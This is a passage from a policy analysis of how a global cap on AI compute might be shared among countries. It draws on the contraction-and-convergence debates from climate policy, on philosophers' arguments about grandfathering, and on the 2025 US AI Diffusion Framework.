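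An early date would also do less than it seems to stop the United States from making the decisive advance. Under a level cap of 20 million H100 equivalents, the US share of 4% would be 800,000. Running at half their rated speed, these could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. Convergence would instead change how much computing power is left to run the resulting system, and in which countries. If one model can do the work of many people, each country's share of compute may largely determine how much of that work it can get done.

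That effect would continue long after the first such system appears, so convergence in 2036 could still be valuable if AGI arrived in 2030. But convergence might not happen, because a country that already has the system might no longer need anything from the others and would have a strong reason to stop giving up compute halfway. An early date shortens the time everyone has to rely on that country's promise.

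### The case for a later date

A poor country can't do much with a compute allowance if it has nowhere to run the chips. The World Bank lists what keeps private companies from building data centres in poorer countries: high entry costs, weak energy and digital infrastructure, uncertain regulation, too few local customers and a shortage of people who know how to use cloud services. In June 2025, low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, where customers rent space for their own servers. Rich countries face limits too, and Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have all temporarily paused new data-centre construction to protect their electricity grids.

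The convergence year determines how fast the newcomers have to build to use their whole allowance at home. The figures below assume a level cap, and the last row uses the 30-gigawatt total.

| | Equal in 2030 | Equal in 2036 | Equal in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year growth in compute, rest of the world | 4.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| First-year growth for a country with 1% of the population and 0.01% of the compute | 26-fold | 11-fold | 5-fold |
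| Data-centre capacity the rest of the world must add each year | 5.2 GW | 2.1 GW | 0.9 GW |

The world's computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. A ten-year transition would require the rest of the world to expand about that fast in the first year. That is demanding, though companies have shown that it is physically possible where money and electricity are available. A four-year transition would require much faster growth from countries with less of both. The poorest countries would fall behind even with a date of 2050, because they start with so little computing capacity that any steady increase would be enormous relative to what they have.

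On these figures, the rest of the world has about 1.5 gigawatts of AI data centres. To reach equality in 2030, it would have to add more than three times that amount every year, which would mean building power lines and generating plants as well as data centres. Governments would first have to conclude the agreement. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force after it was adopted, and an AI treaty that took as long would not enter into force until after 2030.

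Poorer countries may also lack demand for computing. The United States supplies an estimated 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought about 84% of American cloud exports, lower-middle-income countries bought 2%, and low-income countries bought almost none. Some of this gap exists because poor customers can't afford the prices, and that part would change if their governments had compute to give away. But a hospital also needs digital records and trained staff before it can make much use of an AI system.

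A sudden cut in American capacity would also hurt the foreign customers behind those export figures. Banks in Frankfurt and software companies in Toronto rent American servers, and under a rule that counts chips where they are located, their service would depend on another country's allowance. If the shares became equal in 2030, the American allowance would fall by 24% in the first year and by 82% in the last. If they became equal in 2050, it would fall by 4% in the first year and by 43% in the last.

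All of these objections are weaker if countries can trade allowances. A government with no data centres could accept its full share in 2030 and lease it to an American company, which would pay to keep its chips running. To keep all its present compute under a level cap, the United States would need extra allowances for 14.2 million H100 equivalents in 2030. Each $1,000 in the annual price of an allowance for one H100 would cost the United States about $14 billion a year. With a convergence year of 2036, it would need extra allowances for 5.7 million H100 equivalents in 2030, and each $1,000 would cost it about $6 billion.

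Poorer countries could spend the income from leasing their shares on power stations and training, and then gradually lease out less and use more themselves, so American companies could not count on the supply lasting. The Inter-departmental Analysts Group similarly warned that Britain could not expect to buy large amounts of cheap emission savings once developing countries had equally strict carbon targets.

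Countries could also use their allowances on chips abroad, so a university in Lagos could rent capacity in Virginia without waiting for a local data centre. If countries can either trade their allowances or use them abroad, the shares can become equal on paper much sooner than the hardware can spread. The case for a late date is therefore strongest if negotiators forbid both.

### Conditions instead of a date

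Negotiators who can't agree on a year might agree that the shares become equal after a certain event. Nobody would then need to forecast AI progress or the speed of construction in Africa. But any such rule lets some party delay convergence by preventing the event.

The Regensburg Formula ties convergence to progress in lowering the cap. Wittmann and Wolfsteiner prove that, at any point, each country has completed the same fraction of its planned change as the world has. In the earlier example, governments plan to lower the cap from 100 units to 50. If they stop at 80, they have completed 40% of the cut, so the United States keeps 45.8 units indefinitely and the rest of the world stays at 17.8 instead of reaching 37. If they then raise the cap to 90, the American allocation rises to 60.4 units and the rest of the world's falls to 11.4.

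Convergence can therefore stop or reverse without anyone openly breaking a promise of equality. The United States has the most to gain from a slow contraction, and any government with a veto over the cap would also have one over the shares. In this example, a rapid contraction would suit the rest of the world, which would at least put it on the same side as people who want less compute for safety reasons. But if the cap turned out to be unnecessary and governments relaxed it, poorer countries' shares would stop growing or shrink.

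The population weight could instead depend on measured AI capability. The shares might stay as they are until a model passes an agreed set of tests, and then become equal within three years. This would avoid disruption if AI advances as slowly as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects, and speed up the transition if it advances as quickly as Legg expects.

The companies that make the leading models, and the governments with authority over them, could delay the trigger by keeping their best model private, submitting a weaker one or disputing the test. The date would also depend on the definition. Based on the two forecasts, a treaty that used Legg's minimal AGI might trigger convergence almost twenty years before one that used the panel's milestone. Either trigger would come when the leading country had just acquired its greatest advantage, which is the worst time for compliance.

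A safer rule would let the trigger bring a fixed date forward but never push it back. If the convergence year were 2036 and a model passed the tests in 2028, the treaty could move the date to 2031. The United States' share would then fall from 60.8% to 4% in three years, or about 19 points a year. A developer that hid its model could delay convergence by five years at most, from 2031 to 2036.

**Ability to use the share.** Several climate proposals treat countries according to their circumstances. Garnaut proposed letting developing countries' emissions allowances grow at half the rate of their economies whenever that was faster than the basic formula allowed, while developed countries cut faster to compensate. He had in mind fast-growing countries whose emissions per person were already near the world average, such as China. In the Climate Change Authority's version of Common but Differentiated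 Convergence, a country's allowance per person starts to fall only once it reaches a threshold, and every country then has the same number of years to reach the final level.

Applied to compute, Garnaut's rule would oddly give extra help to China, the country with the second-largest stock of AI chips. In the first year of a ten-year transition, China's allocation would rise by only 1.3%, from 15 to 15.2 units. If its economy grew by 4%, the rule would allow a rise of 2%, half the rate of economic growth. The rest of the world's allocation would more than double that year anyway, so the rule would make no difference to it.

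More importantly, a test of readiness would postpone a poorer country's rights, whereas the climate versions postpone its duties. For instance, each country might have ten years to move to an equal share, starting when it had enough electricity and data-centre space to use a tenth of that share. A country that never passed the test would stay at its base-year share.

Many others could keep a country from passing the test. The United States could refuse to export chips, lenders could turn down a power project, and a local electricity monopoly could delay a grid connection for years. A government eager to pass could also put up empty buildings and call them data centres. Large holders would profit from every delay if they could use the unclaimed compute free of charge.

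Negotiators could remove most of that incentive by giving each country its share on schedule, even if the country couldn't yet use all of it. An international agency would lease out the unused part and send the country the income. A readiness test would then determine only when the chips themselves should move. American companies might still prefer slow development elsewhere, since it would leave them more allowances to lease, but they would have to pay for them.

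### Three candidate dates

If countries can trade, the most reasonable of these choices seems to be a fixed date of 2036, which could be brought forward if there is strong evidence of rapid progress. The period until then covers two generations of chips and requires growth at a pace the industry has already achieved. A firm belief that AGI will arrive before 2030 would justify an earlier date, while strict limits on trade would justify a later one. The table lists the assumptions that favour each year.

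| Convergence year | When it is the best choice | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Decisive advances come in the early 2030s. Governments can conclude a treaty almost immediately. Countries may lease out their allowances or use them on chips abroad. | If trade fails, more than half the remaining life of America's 2026 chips falls outside its allowance, and poorer countries can't use most of theirs. |
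| 2036 | Chips last about five years. The rest of the world can expand about as fast as the whole world has recently. What matters is who can run advanced AI from the mid-2030s onwards. | The United States still has about 47% of the compute in 2030. |
| 2050 | Decisive advances come around 2050 or later. Countries must use their allowances at home and may not trade them. Electricity and skills take decades to build up. | If Legg is right, the United States has more than half of the world's compute when full AGI arrives. |

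## Does starting from today's shares reward those who already hold the most?

Until the convergence year, part of every country's allocation depends only on how much compute it held in the base year. If shares converge in a straight line over ten years, base-year shares determine how to divide 90% of the world total in the first year and 50% in 2031. Allocating entitlements in proportion to past or present use is called grandfathering, and critics of contraction and convergence say it involves a lot of grandfathering, obscured by its presentation as a plan for equality.

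Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, trace the word "grandfathering" to racist voting laws in the United States after the Civil War. They see a parallel because in both cases people justify an unjust distribution of rights by pointing to an earlier one.

### What the critics object to

Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018), in *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries*, criticized a study that had rated the European Union's pledges under the Paris climate agreement as fairer than India's or China's. The study used five approaches to fairness. One was pure grandfathering, which would allow the United States nine times India's emissions per person. Two others, equal shares per person and ability to pay, started from grandfathered shares and moved away from them gradually, as contraction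 and convergence does. World emissions had to fall so fast during the transition that the old shares determined how nearly half of the remaining carbon budget was divided.

The critics also reject the usual argument for slow convergence, that a rich country can't cut its emissions immediately. Countries could trade the allowances in the study, so one with too few could buy more and keep its power stations running.

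The same goes for compute. If allowances could be traded freely, equal shares from the first year wouldn't force the United States to switch off any chips, as long as others were willing to sell. But it would have to buy most of its allowances, which it would get for free under gradual convergence.

Dooley and colleagues, a group that includes many of the same people, reviewed sixteen studies of how to divide the effort of cutting emissions. Grandfathering was the most prominent element in the ten that were presented as neutral. The reviewers acknowledge that some people advocate it for practical reasons, but they call it "morally perverse" to treat it as a principle of fairness. They don't think averaging it with a better principle helps, because they see no meaningful midpoint between guaranteeing vulnerable people a decent minimum and guaranteeing wealthy people what they already have.

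A defender of the formula could reply that equality is its only principle, not one of two being balanced. On this view, the population weight, w, sets how quickly countries move to equality, and the old shares are just where they start. This reply is more convincing if the old shares determine only a small part of the total.

### How much of the total follows the old shares

Wittmann and Wolfsteiner prove a theorem that measures this. If population figures stay fixed, a country's base-year share and population share are the same every year, and only the cap and the weight w vary. Adding up the years therefore gives

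share of the total over all years = (1 − W) × base-year share + W × population share

where W, the cumulative population weight, is the average of w, with each year counting in proportion to its cap:

W = (w₁ × cap₁ + w₂ × cap₂ + …) ÷ (cap₁ + cap₂ + …)

Nothing in the second formula depends on the country, so W is the same for everyone.

If shares converge in a straight line over ten years under a level cap, every year counts equally, so W is the average of the ten weights, 0.55. The old shares determine how the other 45% is divided. The United States receives 0.45 × 75% + 0.55 × 4%, or about 36% of the treaty's compute over the decade, which is nine times its share of the world's population.

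A shrinking cap makes this much worse. If the cap falls threefold a year, about two thirds of the decade's compute comes in the first year, when w is only 0.1, and another 22% comes in the second. The table shows how much of the ten-year total the old shares determine in the four-region example.

| World cap | Governed by old shares, yearly allocations | Governed by old shares, continuous change | US share of ten-year total | Rest of the world's share |
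|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks threefold a year | 85% | 91% | 64% | 15% |
| Falls 20% a year | 62% | 67% | 48% | 31% |
| Level | 45% | 50% | 36% | 43% |
| Grows threefold a year | 5% | 9% | 8% | 71% |

The yearly figures are lower because the first allocation comes a year after the base year, when w has already risen to 0.1. The last two columns use yearly allocations.

The critics' figure of nearly half is easy to reproduce. Suppose the world's carbon emissions fall in a straight line to zero over forty years, and shares converge to equality over the first twenty. The old shares then determine how 42% of total emissions over the forty years are divided. If shares became equal only when emissions reached zero, leaving nothing to divide equally, the figure would be 67%.

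Compute under a level cap differs from carbon because the equal shares continue indefinitely. The old shares determine 45% of the allocation over the first ten years but only 22.5% over the first twenty, and the percentage keeps falling. The objection that convergence is hidden grandfathering is therefore weaker for compute than for carbon, unless governments also want the world total to shrink quickly.

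Wittmann and Wolfsteiner add that, for a given total over the period, cutting more at the start gives population more weight overall. More is then left to allocate in later years, when the division is fairer. If the world allocates 1,000 units over ten years in equal yearly amounts, the old shares determine how 45% of the total is divided. If it allocates 50 units a year for five years and then 150 a year for five, that falls to 32.5%.

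But a FLOP in 2027 may not be worth the same as a FLOP in 2036. If the cap stays level and methods improve threefold a year, each later FLOP achieves more, and only 5% of effective compute is divided according to the old shares. In a race to build a decisive system, the early years may matter most. If the value of a unit of compute halves each year, 80% of the total value is divided according to the old shares.

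The low figure is better for people who want AI to diagnose patients or teach children, since those uses don't depend on being first, and the high one for people who fear that whoever leads in 2028 will dominate everyone else.

### Does anyone have an equal claim to compute?

Starting from today's shares rewards the largest holders only if countries have a claim to something more equal. If Americans are entitled to the compute they have, they are the ones who should complain, because under a level cap the formula takes nearly all of it from them.

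Many opponents of grandfathering don't believe in equal shares either. *Just Emissions* (Caney 2012) classes Meyer's formula as a version of the view that everyone should have an equal right to emit, one that lets heavy emitters keep more than an equal share for a while. Caney, who also signed the 2018 critique, rejects every version of this view. He believes in global equality, but not in equalizing emission rights in isolation.

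Caney considers the argument that everyone should have the same right to emit because justice requires that everyone reach a decent standard of living, and everyone needs the same emissions to reach it. He thinks the second premise is plainly false. Some people need more fuel to keep warm, more electricity to run medical equipment, or more transport because of a disability. Derek Bell, who has worked with Caney on climate justice, made a similar case in 2008 against a universal right to equal carbon emissions. Dooley and colleagues agree that emission rights matter only because of what people can do with them.

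This objection is at least as strong for compute. A clinic in Nairobi needs accurate diagnoses, and a model running in Virginia can supply them. Two countries of the same size may also need very different amounts of compute, for instance if one has a large pharmaceutical industry and the other depends mainly on farming.

Chips also belong to the companies that paid for them, so an equal claim to the hardware would be a claim to other people's property.

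A better argument for equal shares is that a world cap would make permission to run a chip scarce and valuable, though nobody made or bought that permission. American companies paid for their chips, but they wouldn't have paid for the permits. If an allowance for one H100 were worth $1,000 a year, a cap of 20 million H100 equivalents would create permits worth $20 billion a year. In 2027 the formula would give the United States $13.6 billion of this, compared with $0.8 billion under equal shares per person.

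The reason for the cap could strengthen the argument. If governments limit compute because more of it would endanger everyone, they are dividing a limited tolerance for global risk. No one created that tolerance, just as no one created the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, and a Nigerian's safety counts as much as an American's.

It's less clear that an equal claim to safety is a claim to an equal share of the dangerous activity. People who live near a chemical plant want it to be safe, and they may want compensation if something goes wrong and a say in its licence, but they don't usually want plants of their own. A cap on total compute is also a poor measure of the risk, which depends more on the size of individual training runs. If the cap exists for some other reason, the argument from risk doesn't apply.

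Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, gives an example that tests this argument. Suppose farmland is plentiful, but farming spoils the countryside that people in a nearby city need for recreation, so the authorities ban new farms. Bovens sees no reason why the ban would entitle everyone to an equal share of the existing farms. The example is persuasive as long as people without farms have other ways to make a good living. If farming were the only way out of poverty, the ban would keep poor people poor, and they would have a strong case for some of the land. How far this applies to compute depends on how much of the economy comes to rely on AI.

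Caney begins with general principles of justice and asks what they imply for emissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* calls supporters of this method integrationists. In *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, McLaughlin (2024) argues against using it to decide how to share the world's capacity to absorb emissions. An integrationist would ask what most helps the people who have the least, and the answer might be electricity, cash or free access to good models instead of chips. That seems right for the hardware, but it doesn't explain why most of the value of the new permits should go to Americans. Equal division is a reasonable default for wealth that nobody earned.

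### Can past use justify a larger share?

Bovens defends grandfathering by building on the English philosopher John Locke, who held that people can come to own unowned land by working it, if they leave enough equally good land for others and don't waste what they take. Some people end up with large plots and others with none, but Bovens thinks the result can still be fair. Once further claims would harm others, people may acquire more land only by buying it.

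He applies this to the atmosphere. The first factories used part of its capacity to absorb greenhouse gases without making anyone worse off, so their owners acquired a claim to keep using it. When that capacity began to run out, the world should have stopped emissions growth, respected existing uses and let newcomers buy emission rights from established emitters. He compares this to a crowded lake where the authorities stop issuing boat licences but let existing owners keep their boats.

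Bovens doesn't think the owners' claim is absolute. Somebody who can't get a boat licence can find another hobby, but a country that can't industrialize remains poor. He borrows a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which every well in a desert dries up except one. If that well survived only by luck, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. Bovens concludes that rights should be "steadily converging but initially unashamedly unequal", with rich countries helping poorer ones pay for cuts and adaptation. This is close to contraction and convergence, except that Bovens thinks the old shares deserve some respect and aren't merely a concession to powerful countries.

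Part of the argument for first users' claims fits compute better than carbon. Bovens cites the political scientist Leigh Raymond on why people accept such claims to grazing land but not to the atmosphere. Working land is tangible and productive, whereas emissions are a by-product that spreads through the air and does lasting damage. Chips are also tangible, and computing is the productive activity rather than a by-product of it.

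The condition of leaving enough and as good for others is harder to meet. Demand for AI compute exceeds supply, so when one company buys a chip, another often has to go without. The United States has also stopped some countries from buying the best chips. A holder that has kept others from buying has a weaker claim to its share than one that merely arrived first.

Timing is an even bigger problem, because Bovens's argument protects only the use that began before further growth became harmful, whether or not anyone knew it at the time. For carbon, he suggests that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then. For compute, the choice of year would almost entirely determine how much is protected, because the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The argument protects about 30% of the stock that existed at the end of 2025 if growth became harmful at the end of 2024, but less than 3%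 if growth became harmful at the end of 2022. If growth hasn't become harmful yet, the argument protects the whole stock, but then it's hard to see why the world needs a cap.

Some people who start from Locke, and some who defend grandfathering, disagree with Bovens. An article on E-International Relations uses a Lockean theory to show that excessive use of a commonly owned atmosphere is unjust. Rudolf Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, argues that Bovens's justification fails and defends grandfathering by appeal to luck instead. Luck seems a better excuse for someone born in a town where everyone has to drive than for a company that chose to buy 100,000 chips.

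Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, argues more modestly that a country's past emissions are a reason to give it a larger share in future, but that other reasons can outweigh this one. His example has two equally rich parties, High, which emits 10 tonnes, and Low, which emits 5. They must cut their total to 10 tonnes. Equal shares would force High to cut by half and leave Low as it was, so Knight would give High 6 and Low 4. High still makes the larger cut, but the division takes account of how painful the change is.

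Australians and Germans had similar incomes in 2009, but Australians emitted 18.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and Germans 9. A limit of 6 tonnes per person would require Australia to cut its emissions per person by 67% and Germany by 33%. Knight suggests limits of 8 tonnes for Australians and 4 for Germans, which would require a cut of about 56% in each country.

He then adds a third party, Poor, whose claim comes first because extra emissions do Poor the most good. Past use therefore matters mainly for dividing what is left among rich countries.

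That condition rules out using Knight's argument to defend the formula for compute. Under a level cap, the ten-year transition gives the United States about 320 units more than equal shares would, where one unit is 1% of the world total for a year. Nearly 311 of them come from the rest of the world, which includes all the poorest countries, and 9 come from China. The European Union, the obvious counterpart to Low, loses nothing. The formula therefore protects High at Poor's expense, the opposite of what Knight recommends.

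Applying Knight's rule only between the United States and the European Union would leave Europeans much worse off. Together the two have 9% of the world's population. If they divided 9 units and gave equal weight to population and past use, the United States would receive 6.2 and the European Union 2.8, instead of the 4 and 5 they would receive based on population alone. Europeans would lose almost half their present compute to make the transition easier for Americans, whose own share would still fall by more than 90%.

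The remaining defence is that people made plans assuming the rules wouldn't change. Knight discusses an argument that people in rich countries have built their lives around activities such as driving, so a sudden cut in emissions would violate their legitimate expectations. He doesn't think this can justify large shares for rich countries, because they would mostly lose luxuries while poor countries would lose necessities. But he counts the cost of the transition as a reason to give heavy emitters somewhat more.

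The philosopher Axel Gosseries, whose view Knight also discusses, would refuse compensation to people who should have known that the old arrangement was obviously illegitimate. For emissions, he puts the cut-off at 1995. Knight replies that ordinary people aren't responsible for their country's policies, and that the harm from a car journey is too remote for the journey to be obviously wrong.

Buying AI chips passes Gosseries's test more easily than burning coal does, because buying them was legal almost everywhere and governments often encouraged it. But Knight's excuses for ordinary people don't cover the buyers, since most were large companies with lawyers and lobbyists, and they bought recently. At the recent growth rate, more than 90% of the stock of chips at the end of 2025 dates from after 2023, the year Miotti published his draft treaty for a global compute cap, so buyers knew that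 people were discussing limits.

An investor can know about a proposal without expecting it to become law. If every published proposal cancelled investors' expectations, nobody could rely on any existing rule. Most of the proposals with numbers were for ceilings on training runs, so even a careful investor might not have expected a limit on total compute. The fairest reading seems to be that a buyer could expect either to use a chip until it wore out, after about five years, or to receive compensation. But no buyer could reasonably expect the United States to keep a privileged share of the world's compute until 2036.

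### Changing the curve

The simplest remedy is to move towards equality faster at the start. If the transition follows the curve w = 1 − (1 − x)², where x is the fraction of the transition that has passed, the old shares determine 28.5% of the ten-year total under a level cap, instead of 45%. Replacing the square with a fourth power lowers this to 15%.

Under a cap that shrinks by a factor of three each year, even the squared curve distributes 73% of the compute according to the old shares, because w is only 0.19 in the first year, when most of the allocation happens. A negotiator who wants both rapid contraction and fair shares would have to make the shares nearly equal from the start.

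If the cap is 20 million H100 equivalents and chips last five years, the straight line leaves the United States without allowances for about 1.3 million H100 equivalents of working chips in 2027. The squared curve raises that to about 2.5 million. American companies could buy the missing allowances if the treaty let them.

An agreement could also protect only the chips that companies bought before it. The weight of the old shares would equal the fraction of the 2026 stock still working. On the earlier assumptions, that fraction falls slowly to 67% in 2030 and then to zero in 2031, so the old shares would determine how 35% of the ten-year total is divided. This matches what investors could reasonably expect, but the American share would drop from about 52% to 4% in a single year. Governments would probably want to make that drop more gradual.

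### Exempting countries that use little

Under Common but Differentiated Convergence, countries below a threshold receive their projected use. The other countries divide the remainder among themselves according to each one's share of the group's past use and population. Höhne and colleagues described the method in 2006, and Wittmann and Wolfsteiner turned it into equations.

In the four-region example with a level cap, a threshold of 95% of the world average per person comes to 95% of 74 units, or 70.3, for the rest of the world. Suppose China and the European Union would exceed their own thresholds without an agreement. In 2028 the outcome depends on how fast the rest of the world's compute would otherwise have grown from its 5 units:

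| Units in 2028 | United States | China | European Union | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 60.8 | 15.4 | 5.0 | 18.8 |
| Exemption, growth of 20% a year | 61.5 | 23.9 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Exemption, growth of 60% a year | 57.8 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 12.8 |
| Exemption, growth of 160% a year | 43.8 | 17.0 | 5.3 | 33.8 |

In the 60% row, the rest of the world receives 5 × 1.6 × 1.6, or 12.8 units, which leaves 87.2 for the other three regions. The United States had 75 of those regions' 95 units in the base year. It has 4% of world population, and the three regions together have 26%. With w at 0.2, its share of the remainder is 0.8 × 75/95 + 0.2 × 4/26, or 66.2%, which comes to 57.8 units.

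The exemption is meant to help the poor, but in 2028 it helps the rest of the world only if compute there would otherwise have nearly doubled every year. With slower growth, much of what the rest of the world loses goes to China, because China has about two thirds of the population of the three regions that divide the remainder.

The climate version of the exemption protects countries from having to cut emissions. Under the standard formula and a level cap, countries with little compute don't have to cut anything. Their allocation rises, and basing it on a forecast of slow growth instead would take away part of the increase. The treaty could avoid this by giving each low user its projected amount or its standard allocation, whichever is larger. But every government would then have a reason to submit a high forecast, and the countries with the weakest growth prospects would gain nothing from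 the exemption.

### Counting past use as a debt

In 2015 Renaud Gignac and Damon Matthews proposed adding a carbon debt to contraction and convergence. A country's debt is the amount by which its past emissions exceeded a share of world emissions proportional to its population over time, and a country that emitted less than that share has a credit.

The same calculation for compute gives a small debt. Suppose the world stock grew 3.3-fold a year to 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and count each year-end stock from 2022 to 2025 as a full year of use. The world then used about 28 million H100-years, an H100-year being one H100 running for a year. If the United States always had 75% of the stock, it used about 20 million more than its population share. The ten-year transition under a level cap would give it another 64 million above an equal share, so most of any unfairness would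 come from the treaty itself.

The moral case for the debt is also weaker for compute than for carbon, because carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 is still warming the planet, while a calculation run in 2023 uses up none of the compute available today. Bovens accepts that rich countries owe something for what they emitted after the atmosphere's safe capacity ran out, and he would use that debt to justify paying poorer countries. On his reasoning, a debt for compute would begin only when growth in compute became harmful.

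The debt would be easier to settle in money than in compute. To repay it in compute, the United States would have to give up its entire equal share, 800,000 H100 equivalents, for 25 years after shares became equal. People elsewhere would then have more compute than Americans. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, said in 2008 that she could not imagine such an arrangement for carbon. The Global Commons Institute reprints her remark to support its formula.

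### Paying for the excess

The most direct answer to the critics is to let the United States keep its larger allocation during the transition but make it pay for the part above an equal share. If the cap stays at 20 million H100s, that excess totals about 64 million H100-years over ten years. For every $1,000 in the annual price of an allowance, the United States would pay $64 billion over the decade, with about $2 billion going to China and $62 billion to the rest of the world.

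If the payments follow the market price, the result is financially the same as giving everyone equal shares in the first year and letting the United States buy back what it needs. The only practical difference is that the treaty guarantees the supply, so no group of sellers could refuse to trade or drive up the price. If the treaty fixes a price below the market's, the gap between the two prices is still a gift to the United States.

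Payment fits the arguments better than the other remedies. Companies keep the chips they bought, and people everywhere share the value of permits that nobody earned. Payment also addresses Knight's concern about painful transitions, because the chips keep running. The United States could reasonably ask for a discount in the first few years, while companies are still using chips they bought before the agreement.

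Money can't replace lost time, however. For each $1,000 in the price, people in the rest of the world would receive about $2 each on average in 2027. If that year's compute decided which country led in AI for decades, they would have sold their share of that compute for very little.

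## Does a gradual transition make agreement more likely?

Meyer favored a gradual transition because a country that would refuse to give up most of its share at once might agree to do it slowly. In the four-region example, with equal shares in 2036, the United States gives up 14 of its 71 percentage points by 2028, the last full year of the current presidential term. The delay makes a treaty easier to sign, but it leaves later governments to carry out most of the reduction.

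Rich countries have sometimes kept a promise of this kind. In 1994 they agreed to phase out their quotas on imported textiles and clothing over ten years, and they left about half of the change until the last day. The quotas ended on schedule in January 2005, although the United States and the European Union soon put temporary limits on some Chinese goods. But the promise was part of a larger trade deal that gave rich countries things they wanted, such as stronger protection for patents. Textiles also differ from AI compute in that nobody expected them to decide the balance of power.

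### The climate record

Contraction and convergence came up in the closing session at Kyoto in December 1997, during an argument about emissions trading. According to the Global Commons Institute's transcript, Zimbabwe, speaking for the African countries, wanted the text to mention a global ceiling and a date for contraction and convergence, because countries can't trade entitlements that nobody has defined. The American delegate replied that such ideas might be elements of a next agreement. Supporters of the formula took this as near-acceptance, but it may just have been a polite way to end the discussion. The Kyoto Protocol set separately negotiated targets for rich countries and none for developing ones.

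Contraction and convergence would have met one of the US Senate's demands by giving every country a limit. Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without new commitments from developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. But the formula would also have required far larger American cuts than the 7% in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States signed the protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Since the 7% cut did not survive a change of government, a fifty-year programme of deeper cuts would have been at risk at every election.

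By 2009 the formula had some prominent supporters. The Global Commons Institute lists Joke Waller-Hunter, who ran the UN climate secretariat and said in 2003 that the goal of the UN climate convention "inevitably requires" contraction and convergence. John Prescott, a former British deputy prime minister, called it the only way to get everyone to agree. Adair Turner told members of parliament that he couldn't imagine a feasible and fair deal without roughly equal emission rights per person by mid-century. Angela Merkel expected emissions per person in emerging economies to meet those of industrialised countries eventually, and thought a proposal along these lines could bring emerging economies into the negotiations. In the quoted remarks, she supports equal emissions per person but doesn't name the formula.

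Few of these people could commit a government. Merkel could, but she didn't turn her remark into a treaty proposal that other governments adopted. Britain probably went furthest. Turner described "contract and converge" as the core of its climate law, which set a national target for 2050. But a government can use the formula to choose its own target without other governments agreeing to the formula. World Bank and UN reports from 2009, which the institute reprints, describe contraction and convergence as one of several competing proposals and don't suggest that governments were about to choose it.

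At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, rich and developing countries argued over what an equal division would mean. The Guardian published a leaked Danish draft and reported an analysis of it by developing countries. They calculated that in 2050, after forty years of transition, the draft would let people in rich countries emit 2.67 tonnes each, nearly twice the 1.44 tonnes allowed for people in poor countries.

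China objected to long-term targets even when they applied only to the world as a whole and to rich countries. The writer Mark Lynas, who attended the final talks with the Maldives delegation, reported that Chinese negotiators insisted on removing two goals for 2050: halving world emissions and cutting rich countries' emissions by 80%. This is one participant's account, but the objection is understandable because the two goals together imply a limit on developing countries' emissions. If rich and developing countries each emit 50 units, halving the total leaves 50 units, and an 80% cut leaves rich countries with 10, so developing countries may emit only 40. They would have to cut their emissions by a fifth while their populations and economies grew.

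Nearly every government joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which has no formula for dividing a world total. Each country instead writes its own pledge and updates it every five years. Governments reached this wide agreement by dropping the attempt to allocate shares rather than by phasing the shares in gradually.

### Why delay was not enough

A slow transition reassures the countries that have to give something up, but it disadvantages the others. Many developing countries already objected that the formula ignored past emissions. The World Bank report describes a rival plan, from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, that would have given everyone an equal emissions budget for 1900 to 2050. By that measure, rich countries had a debt of about 460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about $6 trillion at the report's price of $13 a tonne. (The report prints $59 trillion,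 apparently by mistake.) Any further delay would have increased the debt.

China, the second most important party, also had almost nothing to gain from the formula except a limit on the most important one. Its emissions per person had already passed the world average by 2009, so equal shares would soon have restricted it. It would be in the same position with compute, because its starting share is close to its share of world population.

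The formula also requires governments to agree on the total, the date, the curve and the population figures at the same time. The World Bank report notes that the level at which emissions per person converge, the path and the date would all be negotiable. That flexibility made the idea easier to endorse, because people could each imagine a version that suited them, but it helped negotiators much less because they had to agree on a single version.

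The climate record contains no case of a major emitter accepting equal shares because the transition was slow. This does not prove that faster convergence would have done better, since a faster schedule would probably have lost the support of rich countries sooner.

### Quotas that the leading country wrote

The closest precedent for national limits on compute is the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule from January 2025. CSIS describes how it divided the world into three tiers:

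| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | 49,901 H100 equivalents each through 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Exporters should expect a refusal |

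The tier 2 limit covered the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 H100 equivalents didn't count towards it. Companies in tier 2 that met strict security conditions could apply for a separate licence, which would have let them install up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027.

The limit did not depend on population. India and Switzerland had the same one, which gave Switzerland about 160 times as much per person. Dividing 20 million H100 equivalents equally among the world's people would give India around 3.5 million, or 70 times its limit. The limit was also a fixed amount, so its share of the world's stock would shrink as the stock grew. That share was 0.25% at the end of 2025 and would be less than 0.04% two years later if the stock grew 2.6-fold a year.

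According to CSIS, the rule aimed to keep tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI and to stop chips from reaching China. It also protected the American share directly by requiring American companies with a general licence to build abroad to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. They could put no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. On the ten-year path to equal shares, the American share of the world's compute would fall below half in 2030.

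CSIS predicted that the rule would cause resentment, and that some countries might move closer to China while others might form a bloc and build a less advanced but more independent AI industry. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

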